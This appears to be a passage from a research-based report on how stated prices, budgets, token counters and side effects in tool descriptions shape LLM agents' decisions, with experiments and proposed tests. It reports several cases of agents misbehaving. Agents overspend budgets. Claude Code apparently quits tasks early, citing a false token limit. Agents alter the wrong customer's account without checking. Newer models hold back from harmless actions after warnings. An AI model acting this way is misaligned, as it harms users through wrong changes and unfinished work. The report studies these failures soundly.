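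All five models had solved these tasks before the researchers added costs and alternative tools, but then failed on 9% to 18% of them. The pressure to save money may have led them to pick unsuitable tools. The extra tools may themselves also have caused errors, as they did elsewhere in the same benchmark. Some of the earlier successes were probably lucky, so the models would have failed a few tasks on a second attempt anyway. Testing the models with the same enlarged set of tools but no cost labels would help separate these explanations.

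Both benchmarks tell the agent to minimise total cost. A tool description that only states a price, such as "Each call costs 50 cents", leaves the agent to decide how much that price matters compared with the quality of the result. An order to minimise cost removes that choice and can lead to bad decisions, because the agent should then pick an $8 plan over a $9 plan even if the extra dollar buys a much more reliable answer. An agent that does well on these benchmarks can find a cheap plan when told to, but it might still ignore the same prices in ordinary use.

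A tester can separate the effect of prices in tool descriptions from the effect of an instruction to keep costs low by running the same tasks with prices, the instruction, both, or neither. If the agent chooses cheaper plans only when it gets both, the tool descriptions need that instruction in the system prompt. If the instruction has the same effect without any prices, the agent is probably just making fewer calls.

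### Staying within a budget

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, tested agents that had a fixed sum to spend. They used 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a benchmark built on real web services, and offered about 20 relevant tools for each task. The benchmark has no prices, so they gave each tool a random price between 5 and 50 credits per call. The budget was 50 credits, slightly less than the price of two calls at the average of 27.5. A task counted as solved only if the agent stayed within the budget.

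In one condition the agent received no information about costs. In the other, the descriptions listed the prices, the user's request stated the budget, and the harness reported the total spent and the amount left after each call. Nothing stopped the agent from overspending.

| | GPT-4.1 mini, no costs shown | GPT-4.1 mini, costs shown | GPT-5 nano, no costs shown | GPT-5 nano, costs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
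| Tasks over budget | 65.5% | 32.8% | 75.3% | 12.4% |
| Tasks solved within budget | 19.1% | 30.9% | 18.1% | 48.5% |
| Average spending per task | 102.1 | 43.4 | 145.8 | 38.1 |
| Average price per call | 28.2 | 24.2 | 27.8 | 20.1 |

The cost information clearly changed both models' behavior. When they couldn't see prices, they chose tools that cost close to the average, as randomly chosen tools would. With prices they chose somewhat cheaper tools, but most of the saving came from making fewer calls. Dividing spending by price suggests that GPT-4.1 mini went from about 3.6 calls a task to 1.8, and GPT-5 nano from 5.2 to 1.9. The experiment can't show which piece of information was responsible, because the models received the prices, the budget and the running total together.

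GPT-4.1 mini still overspent on a third of the tasks. In one such run from the paper, a user asks for Google's quarterly cash flow, balance sheet, income statement and financial ratios. The agent buys the cash flow for 38 credits, and the harness reports that 12 are left. The agent writes that it will use the remaining 12 credits for the balance sheet, calls a tool that costs 23, and finishes 11 credits over budget.

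Liu and colleagues' remedy is a planner called INTENT, which checks each call before the harness runs it. A small language model imitates the tools and returns results as if every call had worked, so that the agent reveals the rest of its plan. A second small model estimates the probability ρ that each call will give the agent what it wants. If the agent keeps retrying until a call succeeds, and each try has the same chance, it will need 1/ρ tries on average. A call with price *c* therefore has an expected cost of *c*/ρ. INTENT allows the next call if the agent can afford it and

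γ × (*c*₁/ρ₁ + *c*₂/ρ₂ + …) ≤ remaining budget.

The factor γ sets how cautious the planner is, and the researchers used 0.5. In the Google example, INTENT gave the 38-credit call a 35% chance of success and an expected cost of about 109 credits. The plan also included an 11-credit call with an expected cost of about 11. Multiplying the total by γ gives 60, which exceeds 50, so INTENT blocked the 38-credit call and showed the agent these estimates. The agent then proposed a cash-flow tool that cost 7 credits, but INTENT put its chance of success at 2% and blocked it too. INTENT allowed a third tool, which cost 9 credits. The agent then bought the income statement and the balance sheet as well, spending 43 credits in total.

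With INTENT, GPT-4.1 mini solved 63.8% of the tasks and GPT-5 nano solved 76.0%, and neither ever exceeded the budget. Looking ahead accounts for only a small part of the improvement. A version that checked only the next call and its chance of success solved 60.2% with GPT-4.1 mini. Another version replaced the estimates with each tool's past success rate and solved 62.7%. This suggests that listing a success rate beside the price would be a simple way to improve a tool description. A price of 7 credits is misleading if the tool usually fails, and the success rate would let the agent work out the price of a useful result.

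The planner used about three times as many tokens as agents given prices and a running total, and those tokens did not count towards the 50 credits. A language model judged which tasks were solved, and such judgements can be lenient. The researchers present the Google run as a success, although its final answer estimates current liabilities by subtracting shareholders' equity from total liabilities, which isn't a valid calculation.

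### What a running budget display changes

A running display of the budget can also help an agent that makes too few tool calls or uses them badly. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that web-search agents did not improve when the researchers only allowed them more tool calls. The researchers attribute this to a lack of "budget awareness". They added a Budget Tracker, which keeps the agent informed about its budget throughout the task, and found that a larger budget then improved results. A fuller system, BATS, also adjusts how the agent plans and checks its work to fit the remaining budget.

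Liu and colleagues reran BATS on their own priced tasks, with a block on overspending. With GPT-4.1 mini, BATS solved 53.0% of the tasks, compared with 30.9% when the agent was only shown prices and a running total. With GPT-5 nano, it solved 52.8%, compared with 48.5%. BATS used more than seven times as many tokens with both models. Both conditions displayed spending information, so the gains must come from the block, the extra planning and checking, or both.

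The price test by Wu and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of a display. In that test, most models rationed their searches better when the prompt stated how many were left. A useful display may therefore need to convert the remaining budget into a number of searches, showing "enough for 3 more searches" instead of "$1.50 left".

When tools have different prices, the harness can't give a single number of remaining calls, but it could list the tools that the agent can still afford. In the annual-report example, the display after the first call would show 55 cents left and list `fetch_report` and `read_table`. The agent could afford either one, but the two together cost 80 cents, so a list that is accurate for the next call could still lead the agent to start a plan it can't finish.

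### Telling three failures apart

An agent may overpay because it didn't read the prices, because it read them but compared the plans badly, or because it found the best plan but didn't follow it. Total spending and the share of tasks on which the agent follows the best plan can be the same in all three cases, so each failure needs its own measure.

| Failure | What the tester does | Result that points to this failure |
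|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't read the prices | Asks for each tool's price in a separate session, and compares the average price the agent pays with the average on offer | The answers are wrong, and the agent pays about the average |
| It reads them but computes badly | Has the agent list the plans and their totals, then gives it the correct totals | Plans are missing or sums are wrong, and the choice improves with the correct totals |
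| It computes well but doesn't act on the result | Compares the plan the agent wrote with the calls it made | The written plan is right and the calls differ from it |

In the annual-report example, an agent that makes the three small calls might write that `get_figure` costs 70 cents and the three calls cost 60 cents. It has read at least one price but added the others wrongly. If it writes the correct totals, 70 cents for `get_figure` and $1.00 for the three calls, and still makes the three calls, bad arithmetic doesn't explain its choice. Asking for a written comparison can change what the agent does, so the tester also needs runs without the request.

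The published results contain some evidence of each failure except the first. Both models that Liu and colleagues tested paid less per call once they could see prices, so they were reading at least some of them. The models tested in CostBench had trouble with nearly equal totals, which looks like poor computation. They also made redundant calls, which is closer to failing to act on a plan, though Qian and colleagues attribute these calls to agents losing track of what they have already done.

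The run that overspent on Google's accounts is harder to classify. The agent repeated the remaining budget correctly but never mentioned that the balance sheet cost 23 credits. It may have overlooked the price, or seen it and failed to compare it with the 12 credits it had left. A tester could rerun the task from that point with one added line: "12 credits left; the balance sheet costs 23." If the agent then stops or picks a cheaper tool, it was missing the comparison, which the harness can supply. If it makes the call anyway, better information won't keep it within the budget, and the harness has to block the call.

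## When an overstated cost makes agents avoid useful actions

When a tool description overstates what a call costs, the agent may skip calls that were worth making. This error tends to last longer than an understated price, which can lead the agent to overuse the tool and run up a bill that someone has to pay. When the agent avoids the tool, there is no bill or record of how long a call takes, so nothing draws attention to the error.

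### Why avoidance goes uncorrected

Suppose the search tool from earlier, with gains that range evenly from $0 to $4, is described as costing 50 cents per search but actually costs $3. Over 100 tasks, an agent that believes the description searches about 88 times and appears to spend $44, but the bill comes to about $263. Whoever pays the bill will probably ask why it is so high. The error costs the user about $78, according to the formula for the average loss.

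If the description lists a price of $5 but the true price is 50 cents, the agent never searches and the bill is zero. The user still loses about $153 over the same 100 tasks, because the search tool would have been worth $1.53 a task if its price had been stated correctly. This is about twice the loss from an understated price, but nobody notices it because it doesn't show up on the bill.

The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March named this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. An agent that keeps notes between sessions can make the same mistake from its own experience, even if the tool description is accurate. Suppose a test run takes 4 minutes three times out of four and 20 minutes otherwise, for an average of 8, and is worth running as long as the average stays below 10. The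 agent records its average so far and stops running the tests once that passes 10. If the first run takes 20 minutes, it stops immediately. If the first takes 4 and the second takes 20, it stops after the second, because its average is 12. The chance that it stops within two runs is about 44%, although the tests are worth running. An agent whose first runs happen to be fast keeps testing, and the later runs correct its estimate.

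The argument holds only if the true cost is hard to learn without calling the tool. If the provider publishes a price list that the agent can read, or if other users of the tool record what they paid, the error can be found without this agent making a call.

The overstatement also has to be large enough to stop nearly every call if it is to stay hard to detect. At a stated price of $3, the agent in the example still searches on 25 of the 100 tasks, and each search adds a 50-cent charge to the account. Anyone who compares those charges with the description will find the mistake. A harness can produce the same evidence by occasionally forcing a call regardless of the stated price. In this example, forcing a search on one task in 100 costs at most 50 cents per 100 tasks, but forcing calls is unsafe with a tool that might delete something.

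Finally, someone has to compare the bill with the description and correct the text. A new session normally starts from the same description, so an agent that discovers the true price will read the false one again next session unless the harness saves what it learned. The person who maintains the description therefore usually has to make the correction. That person may not notice overuse either if it takes up a colleague's time on approvals, which appears on no invoice.

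Skipped calls show up only as worse results. On the tasks where a search raises the chance of a right answer from 70% to 90%, an agent that never searches gets 20 more answers wrong in every 100 than one that always does. A developer who sees those errors is more likely to blame the model than a price in a tool description.

### Counters that understate what is left

Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing how many useful calls agents skip when they are given a tool's true price and when they are given a false one. The closest evidence is about counters that understate how many tokens the agent has left.

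Understating an agent's token budget works like overstating an action's cost, because it makes each token seem scarcer. If an agent has 400,000 tokens left, reading a 10,000-token test log uses 2.5% of them. If the prompt lists only 40,000, the same log appears to use 25%, and the agent may sensibly skip it or wrap up the task.

*What Anthropic Did This Time*, a blog post from Dustin's AI Lab, describes a similar problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In April 2026, users complained on Reddit that the agent gave shorter answers, refused to call tools, and stopped tasks halfway with a message that the token budget was running low and a recommendation to start a new session. In their session logs, they found the text "40000 tokens left" in the prompt. According to the blog, this number was fixed in the software and unrelated to how many tokens the user had left.

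This is weak evidence that the line caused the early stopping. The blog relays user reports, without a count of affected sessions or a comparison with sessions that lacked the line. It also doesn't establish what the number was meant to measure. Other changes to Claude Code in the same period could explain some of the complaints. In its review of that spring's quality problems, Anthropic names three causes: a change to the default amount of reasoning, a bug involving idle sessions that it fixed on 10 April, and an instruction to write less in the system prompt from 16 to 20 April. It does not list a token counter. Any of the three might make an agent do less work, but none obviously explains why Claude would give a low token budget as its reason for stopping.

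Wondering About AI's *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* describes a small experiment that tested the effect of a false token limit. It used 250 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, covering five tasks such as fixing bugs, renaming functions across 13 files, and writing a plan followed by code. In one condition, the prompt said that the model had about 500 tokens left for its response and should be efficient, when it really had far more. The author expected this to hurt performance because Anthropic's researchers had found an internal pattern in the same model, which they labelled "desperate", that becomes active as the model uses up its tokens. Artificially strengthening that pattern had led the model to take shortcuts.

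The model completed all five tasks correctly every time, with or without the false counter. With the counter, however, the planning part was 35% shorter relative to the code on the task that asked for a plan. A real limit of 250 tokens that the prompt didn't mention did much more harm. It cut off 82% of responses in the middle, and only 56% of responses counted as correct.

False counters may still harm agents. Each task in this experiment needed a single written response with no tool calls, so the model had no useful call to skip. The prompt combined the number with an instruction to be efficient, and that instruction alone could have shortened the plans. The scoring looked for expected patterns in the text instead of running the code, and each task had only ten runs in this condition. The author calls it a $20 experiment. The experiment does show that a false budget can change how a model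 works while the final score stays the same, so a tester who recorded only task success would have missed the effect.

Cognition reported a related problem in 2025 after rebuilding its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model tended to underestimate how much room it had left in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. It then took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it still had plenty of room. Cognition enabled a one-million-token window but capped the agent's use at 200,000 tokens, and reported that the model then worked normally.

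This is a developer's observation, not a measured comparison, but it adds to the Reddit reports because Cognition changed how much context the model appeared to have and saw the early stopping go away. The wrong figure was the model's own estimate, so editing a tool description might not have fixed it. The remedy also makes the model overestimate its usable context by up to 800,000 tokens, so the harness has to summarise or end the session before it reaches the real limit.

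A counter that updates is easier for an agent to check than a fixed statement of cost. Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown*, the documentation of a program that coordinates agents, describes a line at the start of each turn that shows the tokens, dollars and steps remaining, for example 18,420 tokens out of 64,000. The line is meant to let the agent finish properly before the program shuts it down, so stopping early is the intended effect when the figure is true. If the counter still showed 40,000 tokens after the agent had read a 10,000-token log, the prompt would contain evidence of the error. When a tool's description overstates its cost, the agent has no such evidence until it calls the tool. It is unclear whether models notice a frozen counter, but a tester could easily find out.

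### A waiting tool and the lifetime of a cache

The cost of waiting may be another case. An agent that has started a ten-minute build has to decide when to check on it, and the cost of that check depends on how long the agent has waited.

Claude Code sends the whole conversation to the model with every request. The provider stores the processed form of the unchanged part in a prompt cache and charges much less to read it back. The cache expires if it goes unused for too long. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes, with a one-hour option. After the cache expires, the next request has to write it again, which costs 1.25 times the normal input price for a five-minute cache and twice the normal price for a one-hour cache, according to Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*.

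Claude Code can repeat a task on a loop, using a tool called `ScheduleWakeup` to let the model choose each pause, from one minute to one hour. The software company Piebald uses a script to extract the prompt text from each release of Claude Code. The 22 June version of its *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026) summarises a tool description named "Snooze" as guidance on choosing the delay "relative to the 5-minute prompt cache TTL" (time to live, or the cache's lifetime) and on filling in a field for the reason. *Claude Code traces preview*, a collection of recorded sessions, lists fields for a delay in seconds and a reason under `ScheduleWakeup`, so the two names probably refer to the same tool or to versions of it.

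Advice that users have written for the tool assumes the same five-minute cache lifetime. *Choose Loop Wakeup Interval*, by pjt222, recommends pauses of 60 to 270 seconds, which keep the cache alive, or of at least 1,200 seconds, which spread the cost of a lost cache over a long wait. It warns against 300 seconds as the worst choice, because the agent loses the cache and gets only a short wait.

For many users, however, the cache lasts an hour. Anthropic documents which requests get which lifetime:

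| Request | Default lifetime |
|---|---|
| Main conversation, on a subscription within its included usage | One hour |
| Main conversation, on a subscription that has moved on to paid usage credits | Five minutes |
| Main conversation, with an API key (pay per token) | Five minutes |
| Subagents, which are helper agents with conversations of their own | Five minutes |

Boris Cherny, a member of the Claude Code team, made a similar point on Hacker News about the main conversation, explaining that a session loses its whole cache after more than an hour without activity. So a statement that the cache lasts five minutes overstates the cost of every pause between five minutes and an hour in a subscriber's main conversation.

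To estimate the size of the error, suppose the conversation has 100,000 tokens, the build finishes after ten minutes, and input costs $10 per million tokens at the normal rate and $1 per million from the cache, the cached rate Martin gives for Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Reading the conversation from the cache then costs 10 cents, and rewriting an expired five-minute cache costs $1.25. The table leaves out the cost of new text, which is small by comparison.

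| Plan | Cost with a five-minute cache | Cost with a one-hour cache | When the agent sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every 270 seconds | $0.30 | $0.30 | 3.5 minutes late |
| Wait once for 10 minutes | $1.25 | $0.10 | On time |
| Wait once for 20 minutes | $1.25 | $0.10 | 10 minutes late |

If the cache lasts five minutes, frequent checks save 95 cents over a single ten-minute wait. If it lasts an hour, the ten-minute wait is the best plan in every respect, but an agent that thinks the cache lasts five minutes has a reason to avoid it. If the agent checks every 270 seconds instead, the user pays 20 cents more and gets the result 3.5 minutes late. That extra charge is even smaller on the newer Fable 5.1, where Martin puts cached reads at 25 cents per million tokens. If the agent waits 20 minutes, the user pays nothing extra but gets the result 10 minutes late, which costs $10 if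 a colleague whose time is worth $1 a minute is waiting for it. A one-hour cache does cost more to write ($2.00 instead of $1.25 for this conversation), but the agent can't recover the difference by choosing a different pause.

Subscribers never see these prices. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains that the same requests count against their usage limits instead. A subscriber whose agent checks too often would therefore reach the limit slightly sooner and would have no invoice showing the cause.

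The advice to skip from 270 to 1,200 seconds can be wrong even when the cache lasts five minutes. Once the agent has decided to let the cache expire, a ten-minute wait costs the same as a twenty-minute one, and the agent gets the result of this build ten minutes earlier. A 270-second pause can also be too long because, as Martin notes, the five minutes start when the request starts. If the model takes 40 seconds to respond and then waits 270, the next request arrives after 310 seconds, when the cache has already expired. Claude Code's scheduler handles a similar problem in its own code instead of relying on the model. Anthropic explains that tasks set to repeat every five minutes start 15 seconds early, because a run exactly five minutes after the last one would miss the cache.

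The evidence on the two cache lifetimes is good, since it comes from the company's own documentation. The evidence on what the model reads is weaker, because the index summarises the description in one sentence and its release dates from June. Piebald also notes that Claude Code adds large parts of its prompts only under certain settings, so it might show this guidance only to accounts with a five-minute cache. No one has reported measuring the pauses that agents choose with each lifetime. The case therefore shows a plausible way for a stated cost to be right for one customer and wrong for another, but there is no evidence that any agent chose a bad waiting time as a result.

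A description can also become true or false without being edited. When a subscriber uses up the plan's included usage and switches to usage credits, the lifetime drops from an hour to five minutes mid-session. According to Dustin's AI Lab, users also found in April that the lifetime for subagents had dropped from an hour to five minutes without an announcement. A description written in March that stated one hour would have become wrong for those subagents within a few weeks.

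### Crossing the stated cost with the true cost

A tester has to vary the stated cost and the true cost separately to find out whether a false price makes an agent avoid useful calls. The simplest test uses a low and a high value of each, which gives four conditions, and adds two more in which the description states no price, one for each true cost. The harness can charge searches to a pretend account, so a search actually costs $3 within the experiment but costs the tester nothing.

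The table shows invented results for 100 of the $10 tasks. On these tasks, a search raises the chance of a right answer from 70% to 90%, so it is worth making if it costs 50 cents but not if it costs $3.

| Stated cost | True cost | Searches | Right answers | Actual spending | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0.50 | 90 | 88 | $45 | $835 |
| $3.00 | $0.50 | 30 | 76 | $15 | $745 |
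| None | $0.50 | 80 | 86 | $40 | $820 |
| $0.50 | $3.00 | 90 | 88 | $270 | $610 |
| $3.00 | $3.00 | 30 | 76 | $90 | $670 |
| None | $3.00 | 80 | 86 | $240 | $620 |

In the second row, where the price is overstated, the agent runs 60 fewer useful searches than in the first row, and the user is $90 worse off. Yet this row has the lowest spending in the table, so a manager who looked only at the bill would think it the best of the six. In these invented results, the user is also $75 worse off with the false price than with no price at all, which would be a good reason to delete a price that nobody has time to check.

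The fifth row has the same 30 searches and 76 right answers as the second, but in the fifth the agent was right not to search more. To distinguish the two cases, a tester needs to know the true cost as well as the call rate and task success.

In the table, the number of searches depends only on the stated price. This is expected if each task is a separate session and the search result doesn't include the charge, because the agent can't learn the true cost. If agents with the same description search more when the true cost is low, the experiment must be leaking information about that cost, perhaps through an account balance in the prompt or an error message about insufficient funds. The tester can use the earlier sample-size formula to estimate how many tasks are needed to distinguish such a leak from chance.

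The tester should also ask the model what a search costs, again in a separate session. If the model answers $3 and rarely searches, the false price is probably affecting its decisions. If it gives a number that isn't in the description, it has misread the text, and the wording is causing the harm. When the description gives no price, the answer shows the model's default estimate. If that estimate is high, the model may skip useful searches without any false statement, and stating a true low price could then increase its calls.

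### Showing the agent a true bill

The same experiment can test whether an agent corrects itself once it sees the true cost. The tester starts a session with the overstated price of $3, forces one search on a practice task, and has the harness add "Charged: $0.50" to the result. For the remaining tasks in the session, the agent decides for itself whether to search.

A forced search may increase later searches even if the agent sees no charge, because it has seen the tool work. The tester therefore needs a third group that makes the forced search but doesn't see the charge. Suppose the agent searches on 30 of 100 tasks with no forced search, on 38 after a forced search with no charge shown, and on 75 after one with the charge shown. Of the 45 extra searches, 8 come from having used the tool and 37 from seeing the charge.

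An agent may reasonably keep avoiding the tool after one search costs 50 cents instead of the $3 in the description, because the lower charge could reflect a discount, a free trial or an unusually small query. Repeating the forced search three times, with the same charge each time, makes those explanations less likely. If the agent still avoids the tool, its answer to the separate question about price can help explain why. If it answers "$3", it has trusted the description over the charges. If it answers "50 cents", it has learned the price without using it, or is treating the mention of a cost as an instruction to hold back.

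Another version tests directly whether avoidance outlasts overuse. Each agent does 20 tasks in one session, and the harness shows the true charge after every search but never forces the agent to search. An agent given an understated price sees a $3 charge after its first search and can cut back, while an agent given an overstated price sees the true charge only if it searches anyway. If the hot stove argument is right, overuse should shrink between the first ten tasks and the last ten, but avoidance should not. The tester then opens a new session with the same description. If the agent has no saved notes, both errors should return in full.

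This kind of test could be run in Claude Code. One setting switches the main conversation's cache lifetime between five minutes and one hour, which changes the true cost of a ten-minute wait. Piebald's program tweakcc lets users edit individual pieces of the prompt, so the tester can change the stated cost too. The agent would watch ten-minute builds in a self-paced loop, with a description that gives the cache lifetime as five minutes, gives it as one hour, or omits it. After each iteration, Claude Code prints the delay the model chose and its reason, and the usage figures show which cache lifetime applied. The key condition combines the one-hour cache with the five-minute description. If the agent then checks every 270 seconds, but waits ten minutes once the description gives the true lifetime, the false figure was making it avoid the better wait.

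## When costs and side effects are understated or left out

Users usually discover an understated price when the bill arrives, but the bill may not show a side effect that the description left out. If a tool description omits that the tool saves, deletes or sends something, the agent has no reason to avoid calling it. Researchers have measured how often descriptions leave out side effects, but they know much less about how disclosing them changes agents' choices.

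### A lookup that also writes

Suppose a company's `find_customer` tool is described as "Look up a customer by email address." It returns the matching record or, if there isn't one, adds an empty record to the customer database and returns that. Programmers often write functions this way so that the next step always has a record to work with.

A user gives the agent 200 addresses from a conference and asks which ones belong to existing customers. The agent can look up each address for a tenth of a cent, or export the whole customer list for 50 cents and compare the addresses against it. According to the tool descriptions, 200 lookups cost 20 cents, so the agent chooses them. It finds 60 customers and correctly ignores the other 140 records, which contain no names or orders.

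The answer is right, but the database now lists 140 people who never bought anything. If a colleague needs a minute to delete each of those records and a minute is worth $1, the lookups cost $140.20 in total. If nobody deletes them, an agent asked the same question next week will find a record for all 200 addresses.

Suppose the description also says, "If no customer has this address, the tool creates a new record for it." The agent can see that 200 lookups might create many records, so the 50-cent export becomes the better plan. If there were no export tool, the agent could ask the user before starting.

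The sentence shouldn't change every plan, though. When the user wants the latest order of someone who is certainly a customer, the tool writes nothing and the agent should call it as before. An agent that stopped using `find_customer` altogether would be treating the sentence as an instruction to avoid the tool. A tester needs some tasks where the tool would write something and some where it wouldn't, and can try each description with each version of the tool's actual behaviour, as in the test for overstated prices.

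### How often descriptions and code disagree

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the descriptions of real tools with their code. They write Φ for what a tool does and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings. A tool counts as inconsistent if

Φclaimed ≠ Φactual, or Ψactual ⊈ Ψclaimed.

The second condition is met when the code has at least one effect that the description doesn't disclose. A warning about an effect that never happens doesn't count as an inconsistency, so the study can't show how often descriptions overstate side effects.

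The researchers distinguish three kinds of undeclared side effect. The middle column of the table gives their examples, which all use a tool described as "Search local files by name".

| Undeclared side effect | Illustration | Case from a real server |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use of resources | Indexes the whole disk before searching | A tool that returns a document's text also leaves a file on the disk |
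| Lasting change of state | Opens the folder's permissions to everybody | A tool that saves generated code also changes the file's permissions |
| Data sent elsewhere | Uploads the search words to a remote server | A converter for "local" PDF files uploads them to an outside service |

The program DCIChecker collects each tool's main function, the helper functions it calls and any sensitive operations, such as network requests. It doesn't run the code. It then prompts a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether the description and code are consistent, and separately to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers conflict, it uses a third prompt to decide.

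The researchers ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Of these tools, 2,170 had no description at all. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the rest, or 9.93% of all the tools and 11.2% of those with a description. The flagged tools came from 35% of the servers. Most of the mismatches concerned what the tool does, and the most common was a description that claimed more than the code does. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in roughly 470 of the flagged tools (24.8%).

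To check DCIChecker, the researchers examined 200 flagged tools and 200 unflagged ones by hand. They found 8 false alarms and 5 missed mismatches, and report that it is 96.75% accurate and catches 97.5% of mismatches. The 97.5% is too high for the whole collection, because half of the sample was flagged, compared with about one in nine of all tools with descriptions. If 2.5% of all unflagged tools are mismatches, as in the sample, DCIChecker missed about 380 and caught only about 83% of mismatches. About 13% of tools with descriptions would then be mismatched. This estimate is rough because it rests on the five missed mismatches.

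The program may also have missed some tools, because it recognises only four common ways of registering a tool in Python. Such searches can miss many tools. Another audit, *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), counted 319 destructive tools among 1,519 in 40 code repositories. Its automatic extractor had found 188 of the 319 and flagged only 54 as destructive.

Shi and colleagues measured mismatches between descriptions and code but did not run agents on these tools. They inferred the consequences by reading individual cases and reasoning about what an agent would do. The most worrying case was a tool for placing orders on a financial exchange. According to its description, the user would have to approve each order, but the code submitted orders immediately. An agent that relied on the description would have no reason to ask the user for approval itself.

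### Agents that act on an incomplete lookup

An experiment in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the harm. It uses the retail tasks of tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. One of the benchmark's tools finds an account from a name and a postal code. If several accounts match, it returns the first without indicating that there are others. This never matters in the original benchmark, because no two customers share both details.

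The researchers added a second customer with the same name and postal code as the first to 87 tasks and ran 13 agents on them. When the tool returned the second customer's account, the agents changed that account in 23% of conversations, usually without questioning whether it was the right one. They completed the task in 10% of conversations, compared with 65% when there was one customer.

The lookup itself changed nothing, so the harm here came from an undisclosed limit rather than an undisclosed side effect. But the agents failed for the same reason that the one with the conference addresses would, because nothing they read suggested a problem. Returning every matching account reduced the wrong changes from 11.6% to 5.1% of conversations, averaged over the two orders in which the accounts could appear. It also led agents to reveal the other customer's details in 39% of conversations.

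### The protocol's labels for side effects

The Model Context Protocol has offered four optional labels for side effects since March 2025. Each is either true or false.

| Label | What it means when true | Value if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | True |
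| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | True |

A harness that follows the cautious defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that may make changes, including destructive ones, do further harm if called again, and interact with outside systems. The destructive label matters only for tools that aren't read-only. According to Model Context Protocol, harnesses mostly use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, and they differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

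The specification calls the labels hints because they can be wrong, by mistake or on purpose. A tool labelled read-only can still delete files. When the maintainers reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a harness could make of information it can't trust. The maintainers kept the labels but required harnesses to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the documentation of one official software kit, has a stricter rule that developers should never base decisions about tool use on labels from untrusted servers.

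Even correct labels can leave out information an agent needs. The correct labels for `find_customer` would be "not read-only", "not destructive", "safe to repeat" and "no outside parties". An agent could learn from these that the tool writes something, but not that it creates a customer whenever a lookup fails. The labels also can't mark an action as irreversible. Sending an email only adds a message, so a server could reasonably label it as not destructive. Kovalenko and Redchych class it as destructive in their own system because the sender can't take back a message that recipients have read (*Small agents should know what their tools do*, 2026).

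Estimates of how many tools have labels vary widely. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) covers 98,291 tools on remote servers listed in the official registry, and 74.0% of them had at least one label. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) covers 2,766 tools from 195 servers, and 58.8% of them had none. One large publisher may explain part of the difference. In the larger study, 52.8% of tools have both a read-only label and a destructive label, which has no effect on a tool labeled read-only. Excluding that publisher lowers the share to 26.0%, so the publisher must supply at least 36% of the tools. The larger study records the labels but doesn't check them against the code.

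Labels may also fail to reach the model. Kovalenko and Redchych found that the first models they trained received only each tool's name, description and parameters. A developer who wants the agent to plan around a side effect should check that the label appears in the prompt. If it doesn't, the description has to state the side effect.

### Whether warnings also stop useful actions

A warning helps most if it stops harmful actions but not useful ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 16 short tasks, such as "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". The action was irreversible, so when two reservations matched the name, the agent should have asked which one the user meant. The table shows how often agents acted anyway, depending on what they could read. The newest models tested are Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6.

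| What the agent could read when two records matched | Earlier agents (up to 36) | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The first record only | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first record, and a tool description stating that the search returns only the first match | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first record, with a note in the result that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
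| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Disclosing the limit in the tool description had no effect on the earlier agents and worked only partly on the newest. Disclosing it in the search result stopped the newest models almost every time. Position may not fully explain the difference, because the note in the search result also included an explicit warning that other reservations might match, while agents had to infer this from the description. A tester could separate the effects of position and wording by using identical wording in both places.

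The note discouraged agents just as much when only one record matched. In these runs too, the newest models acted less than 15% of the time, although acting would have done no harm. The agent couldn't tell whether there was a second record, so not acting wasn't exactly a mistake.

The researchers prove that no warning can do better in that situation. If an agent reads the same thing whether one record matches or two, it is equally likely to act in both cases before asking a question. Adding a warning to the prompt changes that likelihood by the same amount in both. If what the agent reads differs slightly between the cases, its chance of acting can differ by no more than the statistical distance between what it reads in one case and what it reads in the other. The agent can be selective only if it has information that distinguishes the cases, which a general warning doesn't provide.

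They also tried adding a line to the system prompt that limited the agent to what the user's words authorised. When the search showed one record but a count of two, the earlier agents acted 9% of the time with this line, down from 54% without it. But the line also made most agents act less often when there was only one record, by more than 20 percentage points. More reasoning made one model, gpt-oss-120b, more selectively cautious. When its reasoning effort was raised from low to high, it nearly always opened the second record if the search count showed there was one. At high effort, it acted in fewer than 5% of runs with two records and in almost all runs with one.

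The value of a blunt warning depends on what the agent does instead of acting. Suppose 5 of every 100 cancellation requests match two reservations, and a warning makes the agent 45 percentage points less likely to cancel on those 5 and 20 points less likely on the other 95. On average, the warning stops 2.25 cancellations in the first group, half of which would have been for the wrong reservation, and 19 correct ones in the second. If a wrong cancellation costs $200, the warning saves about $225. If the agent asks the user a question each time it holds back, and each answer takes $2 of the user's time, the questions cost about $43. If it gives up instead, and each completed request is worth $20, the lost work costs about $400.

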